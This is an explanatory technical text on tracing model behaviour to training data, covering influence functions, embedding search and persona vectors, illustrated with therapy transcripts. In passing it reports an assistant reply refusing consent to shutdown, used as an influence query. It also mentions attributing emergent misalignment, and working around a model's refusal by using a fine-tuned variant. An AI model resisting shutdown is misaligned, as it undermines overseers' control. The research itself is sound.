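These correlations are fairly strong, though they fall to between 0.44 and 0.66 without the step that checks the sense of the abbreviation. They are no stronger for the collection a model trained on, or its reproduction, than for the others. For example, counts from RedPajama predict LLaMA's accuracy less well than counts from Dolma, although RedPajama imitates LLaMA's training data. This may be partly because the RedPajama estimates are rougher. Its search index became unavailable during the study, so the researchers borrowed some figures from the other two collections.

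All three collections draw on similar web text, so a term that is common in one is usually common in the others. A count therefore mostly measures how common a term is online. Common terms may also be easier for other reasons, for example because the surrounding words reveal their meaning. We would expect this correlation if the documents taught the models the terms, but these other explanations could also account for it.

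How often text appears in the training data also leaves a lot about a model's behaviour unexplained, because larger models can learn more from similar data. The four original LLaMA models were trained on much the same data, but the two smaller ones never correctly interpreted "AMA" as "advanced maternal age". The 33-billion-parameter model did so 77 per cent of the time, and the 65-billion-parameter model 94 per cent.

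Another of Jia and colleagues' comparisons is closer to an insertion experiment. They wrote 100 questions about jargon from one hospital's discharge notes. MeLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model made by further pretraining a Llama 2 model on medical articles and notes from the same source, answered 84 per cent correctly. The original Llama 2 model answered 61 per cent correctly. MeLLaMA did especially well on jargon that is common in clinical notes but rare online, as expected if the notes contributed. This is better evidence of contribution than the correlations, but a control model trained on the medical articles without the notes would make the evidence much stronger.

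For disputed medical claims, the link between training data and answers is weaker. Jia and colleagues examined twelve claims, including the claim that vaccines cause autism, and had GPT-4o classify documents as supporting or opposing each one. They estimate that 46,000 documents in Dolma support the vaccine claim, 31 per cent of those that take a side on it. Only about 330 support the claim that magnets help arthritis, but they make up 66 per cent of those that take a side on that claim. The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

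The share of supporting documents correlated at 0.28 with how readily models endorsed a claim, and the number of supporting documents correlated at −0.20. With only twelve claims, either correlation could easily be due to chance. The share is still the more plausible measure, because a model trained on many supporting pages may also have trained on far more that refute the claim. For the same reason, the developer in the transcript case should also count sessions in which the therapist sees a client's avoidance and chooses not to label it.

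The wording of the question had a larger effect. When asked directly whether there was evidence for a claim, general-purpose models denied it in 85 per cent of answers and supported it in 10 per cent. When the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How do vaccines contain microchips?", they denied it in 54 per cent and supported it in 31 per cent. The training data was the same in both cases, so a document count can't explain the difference. To measure the documents' effect, researchers would have to vary how many are in the training data and retrain the model, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with simple facts.

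### Retrieval by similarity

Similarity search compares whole texts instead of phrases. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, and the program ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the vector for the model's answer. The search can find a document that makes the same point in entirely different words.

*DataDignity* uses invented encyclopaedia articles, so the right source for each answer is known. Li and colleagues continued the pretraining of nine open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on text that included all 3,537 articles. They then asked the models five short questions about each article. None of the questions had appeared in training. For each answer, a method ranked the candidate documents, and it succeeded if the source article, or a rewritten version that kept its facts, was among the first ten. The candidates also included the anti-documents,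 the decoys described earlier.

The table gives success rates, in per cent, for Qwen3-8B, one of the two largest models. The role-play questions are set in a fictional scenario, and the indirect ones approach the subject in a roundabout way.

| Method | Plain question | Role play | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of word sequences (MinHash) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Embeddings fine-tuned on these articles | 17.4 | 16.1 | 2.3 |
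| Contriever embeddings | 30.1 | 22.3 | 3.5 |
| SBERT-MPNet embeddings | 38.1 | 27.5 | 7.9 |
| SBERT-MiniLM embeddings | 39.7 | 29.1 | 9.1 |
| BGE embeddings | 43.1 | 40.3 | 11.3 |
| SteerFuse | 76.4 | 60.5 | 20.1 |
| ScoringModel | 78.1 | 63.8 | 21.6 |

Li and colleagues developed the last two methods. SteerFuse combines SBERT-MiniLM with a comparison based on the model's internal activity. ScoringModel is a small neural network trained on answers paired with their correct sources. Across all nine models and five question styles, ScoringModel ranked the correct source in its top ten 52.2 per cent of the time, and SteerFuse did so 42.3 per cent of the time. The best existing method for each combination of model and question style averaged 37.3 per cent.

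MinHash did about as badly as picking ten documents at random. It estimates the number of word sequences two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either, so a ten-word answer copied from a 500-word article would score only about 0.02. The eleven existing methods in the test did not include BM25 or a search for exact phrases, so some word-based searches might still work.

SteerFuse's advantage is uncertain. On plain questions it was within about one percentage point of SBERT-MiniLM for five of the nine models, but 37 points ahead for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues report that combining the two signals improved on the better one by only 2.0 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with a 37-point lead.

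ScoringModel's results are more consistent, and the researchers tested it on articles it had not trained on. But training it requires many answers whose sources are already known. A developer with 2,000 transcripts has no such examples, because they are still trying to find the sources. The developer could insert invented transcripts with distinctive facts, train the scorer on answers about those, and hope that it also works on the real ones.

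The searches behind the table's figures all used both the question and the answer, except possibly ScoringModel, whose inputs varied between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, SBERT-MiniLM found the right source for 28.9 per cent of plain questions when given both, but only 3.7 per cent when given the answer alone. Because the questions were written from the articles, a search can find the right article from the question even if the model's answer is wrong. Much of the apparent success at tracing the model's output may therefore have come from matching the prompt.

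The test also measures whether a text supports an answer rather than whether it contributed to it. The right source for an invented fact is easy to define, because each fact belongs to one article and its rewritten versions. For the habit of naming defences, however, hundreds of transcripts might be equally similar to an answer, and the developer would have no reason to think that the top ten results mattered more than the rest.

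### Tracing the labels of two therapy models

Ollswang applied text search to clinical language in *Socioaffective Alignment in Curriculum Learning for Therapeutic AI*, an unfinished manuscript from 2026. The manuscript describes training two models, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and MiniMax M2 (229 billion), on synthetic therapy material that draws on 23 schools of psychotherapy. During training, each model read a session in sections and wrote a short clinical summary, or recap, after each section.

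Ollswang had Claude Opus 4.6 extract every clinical label from the recaps. The labels included standard terms such as "transference", bodily observations such as "chest tightening", metaphors, and compounds such as "inner critic dominance". A program then searched about 15 gigabytes of training text for each label. It used normalised matching, which ignored capitalisation and treated underscores, hyphens and spaces as equivalent.

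| Labels | Number | Found in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| All different labels from either model | 31,005 | 56.2% |
| Labels that both models wrote | 2,156 | 93.1% |
| Labels that only one model wrote | 28,849 | 53.5% |

The last row follows from the other two. Ollswang concludes from the shared labels that both models absorbed the clinical frameworks in the training material and organised them in similar ways. The search found most of these labels in the text, but there are simpler explanations for why the models wrote them.

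The models wrote the recaps with the training sessions in their prompts, so they could copy words from them. If a client says "I was filled with so much anger" and the model writes the label "filled with so much anger", the search will find a match because the session is part of the training text. Ollswang regards the choice of what to label as a clinical judgement. It may be, but a model without therapy training could make the same choice when asked to summarise the session. Both models had also learned words such as "transference" before this training. Ollswang plans comparisons with the untuned models but has not reported any, so the share of labels due to the training is unknown.

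The 93.1 per cent is high partly because of how the shared labels were selected. Two models are much more likely to agree on "hypervigilance" than on a compound of four or five words, and the training text is also much more likely to contain it. The models also read the same sessions, which would lead to further agreement. The 148 shared labels that the search did not find, such as "anxious numb cocktail", are more interesting, because two models seldom produce the same odd phrase independently. But both could have built it from a client's words in the same session, or the training text could express the idea in words that the search didn't cover.

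Licensed mental health professionals reviewed labels and, according to Ollswang, confirmed that even these 148 fit the sessions. Their review is evidence that the labels make clinical sense, but it doesn't show whether the labels came from the training, the session or the model's earlier knowledge.

### Does the falling share show that the models learned to construct?

Ollswang also sorted each model's labels by when they first appeared in training and divided them into five equal groups. The share of labels found in the training text fell from 77.8 per cent in the first group to 54.7 per cent in the last for MiniMax, and from 66.2 to 37.2 per cent for Gemma. Ollswang interprets this as the models shifting from reproducing labels in the training material to constructing their own.

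The counting method would produce a fall even if the models' habits never changed, because each label counts only once, at its first appearance. A model that writes "dissociation" in its first recap and in every later one adds a label found in the training data to the first group and nothing to the others. But new compounds keep appearing throughout training, so they still add to the count in later groups.

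A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a language model writes 2,000 labels in each of five phases. It draws half of them at random from a fixed set of 1,000 standard terms, all of which occur in the training text. The other half are compounds that it uses only once, and half of these happen to occur in the training text. This process is the same in every phase.

With S stock terms and n draws from them per phase, the expected number of stock terms that first appear in phase k is

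$$S\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{(k-1)n}-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{kn}\right].$$

Here S and n are both 1,000, which gives 632 new stock terms in the first phase and 12 in the fifth. The training text therefore contains 1,132 of the 1,632 new labels in the first phase (69 per cent) and 512 of the 1,012 in the fifth (51 per cent). Counting every label each time the model wrote it would give 75 per cent in both phases.

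The next table divides the toy model's labels into five equal groups, as Ollswang does, and compares the percentages found in the training text.

| Group, by first appearance | MiniMax | Gemma | Toy model with fixed habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78 | 66 | 71 |
| Second | 63 | 51 | 62 |
| Third | 63 | 51 | 56 |
| Fourth | 53 | 55 | 52 |
| Fifth | 55 | 37 | 51 |

The toy model's share falls by 20 points, compared with 23 for MiniMax and 29 for Gemma. Its numbers are invented, and other choices would give a larger or smaller fall, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the real decline is due to counting. Real stock terms also differ in frequency, and the rarer ones would keep making first appearances for longer. But a fall of roughly this size is not evidence that a model has begun to construct labels in a new way. Finding the fall in two very different models doesn't change this,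 because the same counting method would lower the share in both.

The toy model does not reproduce Gemma's late drop from 55 to 37 per cent. The drop may reflect a real change, but Ollswang suggests two other possible explanations. The last group covers only a short stretch of training, so a few unusual sessions could have had a large effect. Gemma's shorter recaps may also have led it to put more in each label, and longer labels are less likely to match the training text word for word, whether or not their ideas are new.

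Ollswang calls the results preliminary and "a direction, not a destination", and says the most important open question is whether the models can apply what they constructed to new clinical material. The manuscript's sections on how the trained models perform in use are still placeholders. Elsewhere Ollswang is more confident, for instance in stating that the models are constructing more as training progresses rather than hallucinating more.

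A fairer test would use copies of each model saved before, during and after training. Each copy would write recaps of the same sessions, none of them used in training, and the count would include every use of a label. If the later copies still used a smaller share of labels from the training text, neither first appearances nor differences between sessions could explain the decline. A control model trained on other therapy text would show whether the change depended on this material.

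## Estimating a document's influence from gradients

Retraining a model without a document can show whether the document contributed to an answer, which a text search cannot do, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every document. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports that checking its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours. Influence functions estimate the result of such retraining from the finished model.

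### Deriving the score

Training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training text. For a document z, the loss L(z, θ) is usually the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The document's gradient, g_z, contains the rate at which this loss rises as each weight increases. Training on z moves the weights in the direction opposite to g_z.

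Suppose training on N documents has reached the weights θ* that minimise the average loss, R(θ). At this minimum the gradient of R is zero. If z now gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, and the minimum shifts by a small amount Δ. The gradient has to be zero at the new minimum too, so

$$0=\nabla R(\theta^*+\Delta)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^*+\Delta)\approx H\Delta+\varepsilon g_z.$$

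H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Solving for the shift gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g_z.

Let f(θ) be the behaviour of interest, such as the rate at which the model names defences, and let b be its gradient. A small shift Δ changes the behaviour by b·Δ. The change per unit of extra weight is the influence score:

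$$I(z)=-\,b^{\top}H^{-1}g_z.$$

The minus sign is there because g_z points towards higher loss, while training lowers it. A positive score means giving z more weight would strengthen the behaviour. Adding a second copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N and changes the behaviour by about I(z)/N, while removing z changes it by about −I(z)/N. So I(z)/N estimates the contribution C(z) defined at the start, but for one trained model rather than averaged over seeds.

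Papers differ in their sign conventions. If f is the loss on a test answer, a positive score means the document makes the answer less likely. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so that a positive score means the model would be less confident without the example.

### An example with two weights

Consider a model with only two weights. The behaviour's gradient is b = (1, 2), and the curvature is 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Transcript A has the gradient (−2, 0) and transcript B has (0, −1).

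Without the curvature, the score would be the plain dot product −b·g, which is 2 for both transcripts. Dividing by the curvature along each weight separates them:

$$I(A)=-\frac{1\times(-2)}{4}=0.5,\qquad I(B)=-\frac{2\times(-1)}{1}=2.$$

Transcript B has four times the influence of A. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the curvature as the "resistance" of the other training points. The model quickly gets worse at predicting the other documents as the first weight moves, so A can't move it far. The second weight can move further. With 2,000 documents in the training set, an extra copy of B would raise the behaviour score by about 0.001, and an extra copy of A by about 0.00025.

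### Where large models break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training ended at a unique minimum. Developers usually stop training a large model before it reaches a minimum, and many different settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. The loss is then flat in some directions, so the curvature is zero and H has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the curvature can be negative. Nearly flat directions cause trouble too. If the example had a third weight with a curvature of 0.001, the calculation would multiply even a tiny gradient along it by 1,000.

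The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every curvature. With λ = 1, the scores for A and B become 0.4 and 1. As λ grows, differences in curvature matter less and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product, so the choice of λ can change which documents rank first.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, combine damping with a version of the Hessian that has no negative curvature. The resulting score estimates how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit z better while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they are. It no longer estimates the effect of full retraining. The researchers did not test how well the score matches real changes in training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a model.

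The score also assumes that the change is small and that the effects of separate documents add up. The second assumption can fail badly. Suppose a model's rate of naming defences always equals the share of therapy transcripts in its training data that name them. If 2,000 transcripts do and 100 don't, the rate is 95.2 per cent. Removing one of the 2,000 lowers the rate by 0.0023 percentage points, and the influence score predicts this almost exactly. Adding up the predictions for all 2,000 gives a fall of 4.5 points, but removing them all would lower the rate to zero, a fall of 95.2 points.

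Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that the approximation can be poor for groups because removing many examples may change the weights a lot. In linear models, adding second-order terms brought the estimates closer to the true effects. Low scores for every transcript are therefore not evidence that the transcripts together had little effect.

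### From hospital records to language models

Statisticians have used influence measures since the 1970s to find the observations that most affect a regression. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning. In one test, they used a small image classifier with 2,616 weights, whose training had not fully converged. They removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and continued training. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

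They also trained a logistic regression on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Before training, they removed 20 of the 24 children under ten, choosing only those who had not been readmitted. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

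This error came from very few training examples. Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a larger group, such as all the patients from one hospital, which is closer to the problem of the 2,000 transcripts.

Grosse and colleagues extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. A few training sequences had far more influence on an output than most others, with the top scores roughly following a power law, but the influence was still spread across too many sequences for a handful to account for the output. The researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed some sequences with higher scores.

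One query was an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning; one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top sequences included a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. In a separate search of texts preselected by keywords, the top result was a humorous piece in which a chronically ill person's body, depression and anxiety argue with one another.

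This result bears on the dispute about why chatbots describe themselves in symptom-like terms. It suggests that stories about people and fictional machines can influence such replies even when the stories and replies share few words. But the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the researchers calculated influence on the pretrained model, so their ranking could not include any fine-tuning examples that taught the assistant to talk this way.

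They also found that a sequence had substantial influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, influence fell almost to zero. If this holds for the transcripts, a session in which the therapist names a defence and the client then gives an example could score much lower than one with the same content in the opposite order.

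### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For an eight-billion-parameter model it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by using an iterative method, but this can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as calculating a gradient.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which was similarly accurate in their tests and much faster. It treats each layer separately. In a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, the gradient at each token is the product of two lists of 2,000 numbers, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. EK-FAC uses a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix for each list to describe how that list varies. The two matrices contain 8 million entries, compared with 16 trillion in the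 layer's full curvature matrix. Pairing a direction from each matrix gives 4 million combined directions, and EK-FAC then measures the curvature along each one.

Random projection instead shortens the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which approximately preserves their dot products. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, applied this to gradients of 129.9 million numbers. In one of their tests, a method called TRAK found 36 per cent of the documents it should have found when the gradients were shortened to 4,000 numbers, and 76 per cent when they were shortened to 126,976. For a fully random projection to k numbers, the typical error in the cosine between two unrelated gradients is about 1/√k, or 0.016 for 4,000. This error matters little if one document stands out, but it could scramble the ranking of 2,000 transcripts with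 similar scores.

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature. It relies on the approximation that one small training step on z, with step size η, changes the behaviour by about −η b·g_z. TracIn sums these products over several checkpoints, weighting each by its step size. It therefore doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, but it does not account for how later training on other documents can weaken the effect of an earlier step.

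Approximate unrolling takes some account of that. SOURCE, a method of this kind, divides training into segments and estimates how an effect builds up and levels off in each. In Yu and colleagues' version, a segment of K steps replaces the factor 1/h, for a direction with curvature h, by

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}.$$

For one step this equals the step size η, which gives the plain dot product times η. For many small steps it approaches 1/h, as in the influence score. The table shows the result of each formula for the two transcripts. Only values in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

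| Formula | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Unrolling over 10 steps of size 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Influence score, damping of 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Influence score, no damping | 0.50 | 2 |

The cosine divides each dot product by the lengths of the gradients. It ranks B higher because B's gradient is closer to the direction that strengthens the behaviour, and the curvature does not affect this ranking.

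All these methods are much slower than a text search. For 500 short documents and a four-billion-parameter model, TRAK took Yu and colleagues about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and EK-FAC, TracIn and SOURCE took about three hours each. BM25, the keyword search, took seconds. With 5,000 documents and scores for individual tokens, EK-FAC took 39 hours.

### Aiming the score at a diffuse behaviour

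So far, f could be any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. To study a wording habit, the developer can use the average log-probability of "chest" after the fixed openings described earlier. The gradient of this average can be computed exactly.

Naming defences is harder because the judge gives a yes or no to a complete answer, and that score does not change smoothly with the model's weights. The expected score does, because the probability of each answer changes smoothly. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the judge scores it s(y), the expected score is the sum of p(y)s(y) over all possible answers. Since the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), the developer can estimate the gradient of the expected score from a sample of the model's answers.

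*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* uses this approach to find the examples behind emergent misalignment. The researchers asked the misaligned model 44 questions, sampled ten answers to each, and had a judge model score them from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average score for each question and used the remainders as weights on the answers' gradients. With Q questions and K answers to each, the query is

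$$b\approx\frac{1}{QK}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_{qk}-\bar{s}_q\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(y_{qk}\mid x_q).$$

Here x_q is a question, y_qk is one of its answers, s_qk is that answer's score, and s̄_q is the average score for the question.

In the transcript case, suppose three of ten answers to one client description name a defence, so they score 1 and the rest score 0. Subtracting the average of 0.3 gives those three answers a weight of +0.7 and the other seven a weight of −0.3. The weights add up to zero, so features that all ten answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancel out. Without this subtraction, descriptions of obviously defensive clients would also dominate the query, because most answers to them would score 1. The method might then find transcripts about similar clients, whether or not the therapists in them name defences.

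A description adds nothing to the query if all ten answers to it get the same score, which is a serious limitation for rare behaviours. If a model names a defence in 2 per cent of answers to every description, about 82 per cent of descriptions will have no positive answer among the ten. At a rate of 31 per cent, only about 2 per cent will add nothing. A graded score would be more useful than a yes or no for a slight shift towards pessimism.

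Centring doesn't correct a judge's bias towards long answers. If the judge has this bias, the query will partly point towards length, and the method may pick out transcripts with long-winded therapists. The developer could check for this by comparing the weights with answer length before calculating influence scores.

The researchers also used several shortcuts. Most of their scores were cosines between gradients at the end of training. They took gradients only for the LoRA adapter's weights and randomly projected them to 256 numbers for each part of the network before calculating the cosines. A later section discusses the results of retraining models without the examples this method selected.

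### Training on the output instead

Researchers can also use the influence formula in reverse. If f is the log-probability of one output, then b is minus the gradient of that output's loss, and the score becomes the product of two loss gradients with H⁻¹ between them. Swapping the output and the document leaves this product unchanged. Researchers can therefore train the model on the output and measure how the model's loss on each document changes, instead of estimating how each document affects the output.

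The two-weight example gives the same numbers either way. A small step towards the output moves the weights in the direction H⁻¹b = (0.25, 2). Per unit of step size, this lowers the loss on transcript A by 0.5 and the loss on B by 2.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) developed a method of this kind, called DABGO, in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train two copies of the finished model for ten steps each, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. They scale the steps by an estimate of the curvature along each weight. A document's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. The method doesn't need a gradient for every document, but it needs two passes over the training data for each output.

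The researchers trained two small models from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The Wikipedia abstracts have a fairly uniform style, so the first model mainly tests how well a method traces facts. The books vary in style by author and period. To test a method, the researchers took one training step on the passages it ranked highest and measured the percentage change in the probability of the output.

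| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top passage | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2 | 9 | 43 | 43 |
| BM25 | 159 | 68 | 76 | 104 |
| TrackStar (projected gradients) | 4 | 10 | 62 | 61 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 44 | 15 | 128 | 259 |
| DABGO | 134 | 77 | 98 | 471 |

For the books, DABGO's effect grew from 98 per cent with one passage to 471 per cent with 20, but for Wikipedia it fell as DABGO added passages. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that style usually comes from many passages. This fits the idea of diffuse behaviour, but the evidence is indirect. Even random passages changed the probability of the book outputs by over 40 per cent, so this small model was easy to disturb. The measure also does not distinguish increases from decreases. Because it takes a single step from the finished model, it resembles the calculation that DABGO uses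 to choose the passages.

A small retraining experiment provides better evidence. For four outputs from the book model, the researchers removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest and trained new models from scratch. Removing DABGO's top-ranked passages raised the average loss on those outputs more than removing those of BM25, TrackStar or Gecko.

The experiments don't separate style from subject. In one example, the prompt came from a Civil War novel and the model continued with a rather incoherent first-person account of a battle. The passage DABGO ranked highest was another battle scene from the same book. The tokens that contributed most to its score included several uses of "I", which could reflect narrative style, but also "flag" and "bullets". A search for the origin of bodily metaphors in therapy answers could similarly return transcripts about grief in which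 nobody uses such metaphors.

If the developer takes the absolute value, a transcript that discourages the model from naming defences could rank as high as one that encourages it. Keeping the sign would fix this. The developer could also train the two copies on the score-weighted answers instead of a single output, although Berdoz and colleagues did not test that.

### Which choices matter most

Yu and colleagues tested how much the details of these methods matter. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. Some facts were about made-up functions that always return the same value. Others were rules for sending objects to one of two queues depending on a single property. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In some versions they added decoys, one-line statements that copied the wording of the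 test question but were about a different function.

Attribution became less accurate as more documents taught the same fact. With one document per function, EK-FAC found the right document 70 per cent of the time. With 50 per function, it placed only 45 per cent of the right documents among its top 50. TRAK's score fell from 88 to 7 per cent. This is discouraging for the transcript case, where hundreds of sessions may teach the same habit.

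Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to two ordinary choices. One is the usual loss, −log p, which gives each token a gradient proportional to 1 − p. A token that the model predicts confidently therefore hardly affects the document's score, even if it contains the fact in question. When calculating the gradients, they replaced this loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], which divides each token's gradient by 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.99 then counts 100 times as much as before.

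The other choice is to average over the whole document, which dilutes the signal from a few informative tokens with many irrelevant ones. Yu and colleagues instead averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens. The table shows the percentage of the right documents found, averaged across settings with different numbers of documents per fact.

| Test and method | Usual loss, all tokens | Usual loss, top 10 tokens | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 tokens |
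|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, dot product | 7 | 12 | 99 | 100 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 59 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Functions with decoys, dot product | 0 | 14 | 5 | 99 |
| Functions with decoys, EK-FAC | 6 | 87 | 18 | 100 |
| Sorting rules, dot product | 4 | 5 | 22 | 31 |
| Sorting rules, EK-FAC | 19 | 35 | 48 | 55 |

Changing the loss made far more difference than adding the curvature on the functions without decoys, but the curvature still helped considerably on the sorting rules. The decoys caused such large errors partly because averaging over all tokens favours short documents, and the decoys were only about 12 tokens long while the real documents had more than 200. Adding up the tokens' log-odds scores instead raised EK-FAC's result with decoys from 18 to 99 per cent. A developer whose transcripts vary in length should check whether the shortest ones dominate the ranking.

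BM25 found 96 to 100 per cent of the right documents in all three tests, because the questions and documents shared distinctive words. The tests also favour the new loss, because the models trained on the documents between 4 and 200 times and so probably predicted many tokens very confidently. A model that trains on its transcripts only once would predict their tokens less confidently, and the correction might matter less.

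The researchers also tested the methods by retraining a 300-million-parameter model on a collection of about 1.6 million factual examples. They chose 50 facts, removed the 11,522 examples that each method ranked highest for them, and trained eight new models. With the usual settings, accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 30 percentage points for EK-FAC, 8 for TRAK and 7 for the dot product. With the log-odds, and the top ten tokens where the method allowed it, it fell by 46, 40 and 23 points respectively.

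Removing all the examples annotated as stating the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, although the number removed was the same. As in Chang and colleagues' experiments, support and contribution differed. The model seems to have learned a general pattern of answering from some of the most influential examples. Removing the log-odds selections also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points.

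Choosing the top ten tokens made little difference in this retraining test, and the sorting rules worked best with more than ten. The right number probably depends on the behaviour, because a label such as "intellectualisation" takes up a few tokens of a transcript, while a warm tone may affect almost every sentence. The developer has no known sources to help choose this number, and other methods may rank the transcripts differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. The developer should therefore choose the method, the loss and the number of tokens before looking at any ranking.

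## Tracing traits through internal representations

To get influence scores for a diffuse behaviour, a developer has to score hundreds of answers and calculate their gradients. Another method takes less computation. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, then rank training documents by how far each one pushes the model in that direction. *DataDignity*'s SteerFuse also used internal activity, but to find the sources of individual facts.

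Suppose the developer suspects that the transcripts have made the model slightly more pessimistic about clients, and wants to know which transcripts caused the change.

### Finding a direction for pessimism

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Many traits correspond roughly to directions, so the position of an answer's activations along a direction indicates how strongly the answer expresses the trait.

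In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an automatic way to find these directions, which they call persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. For pessimism about the client, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write about 40 messages from clients, such as "I've started avoiding my friends again."
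2. Have the original model answer each message under two opposite instructions, one to doubt that the client will get better and one to expect improvement.
3. Run the answers through the model and average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer.
4. Subtract the average for the hopeful answers from the average for the pessimistic ones.

If a(x) is the average activation for answer x, and P and O are the sets of pessimistic and optimistic answers, the direction is

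$$v=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}a(x)-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{x\in O}a(x).$$

Subject and phrasing vary from message to message and largely cancel out, while the difference in outlook remains. The method therefore suits diffuse behaviour well, because one direction summarises what many answers have in common. However, the instructed answers are exaggerated, so the direction may fit open hopelessness better than a slight shift from "usually improves" to "may improve".

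The developer could instead train a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to distinguish the two sets of answers. Its weights serve as the direction. A probe can separate the sets more accurately than a difference in averages, but it may rely on any cue that distinguishes them, such as answer length.

Steering tests whether the direction affects what the model writes. The developer adds a multiple of v to the activations at one layer while the model answers. If the direction represents pessimism, the answers should become more pessimistic as the multiple grows, and less pessimistic when the multiple is negative.

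Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried this for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen of the traits were ways a clinician might behave, including empathy, premature reassurance and over-pathologising. A psychologist who did not know the results classed seven of them as desirable and ten as undesirable. Without steering, both models showed six of the desirable traits strongly, and neither showed any undesirable trait as strongly. Steering brought out most of the undesirable traits, so a direction for pessimism about the client could probably be found. The scores came from gpt-oss-20b, and the researchers compared them with another judge's on only three traits, none of them clinical. They did not trace any trait to training data.

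The first steps can fail if a model refuses to write the contrasting answers. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b for "evil" examples, it produced none, so they obtained a working direction from a fine-tuned variant. A developer might need the same workaround if a model will not write answers telling a client that therapy is hopeless.

### Ranking transcripts before training

The simplest ranking uses the projection v·a, which measures how far a therapist's reply lies along the direction. But a model learns little from a reply that it would have written anyway. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the projection of the model's own reply:

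$$\text{score}=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big].$$

Here x is the client's message, y is the therapist's reply from the transcript, and y′ is the original model's reply to the same message. The invented figures below show how the subtraction can change the ranking.

| Transcript | Therapist's reply | Model's own reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client has a terminal illness, and the therapist says it will get worse | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
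| A client is nervous about exams, and the therapist doubts that therapy will help | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| A client is grieving, and the therapist talks at length about sadness but expects recovery | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The plain projection ranks the first transcript highest, although the model already answers in much the same way. The difference ranks the second highest, which seems right. It also gives the third a high score, even though that therapist is hopeful, because the direction in this example responds to sad language as well as to pessimism.

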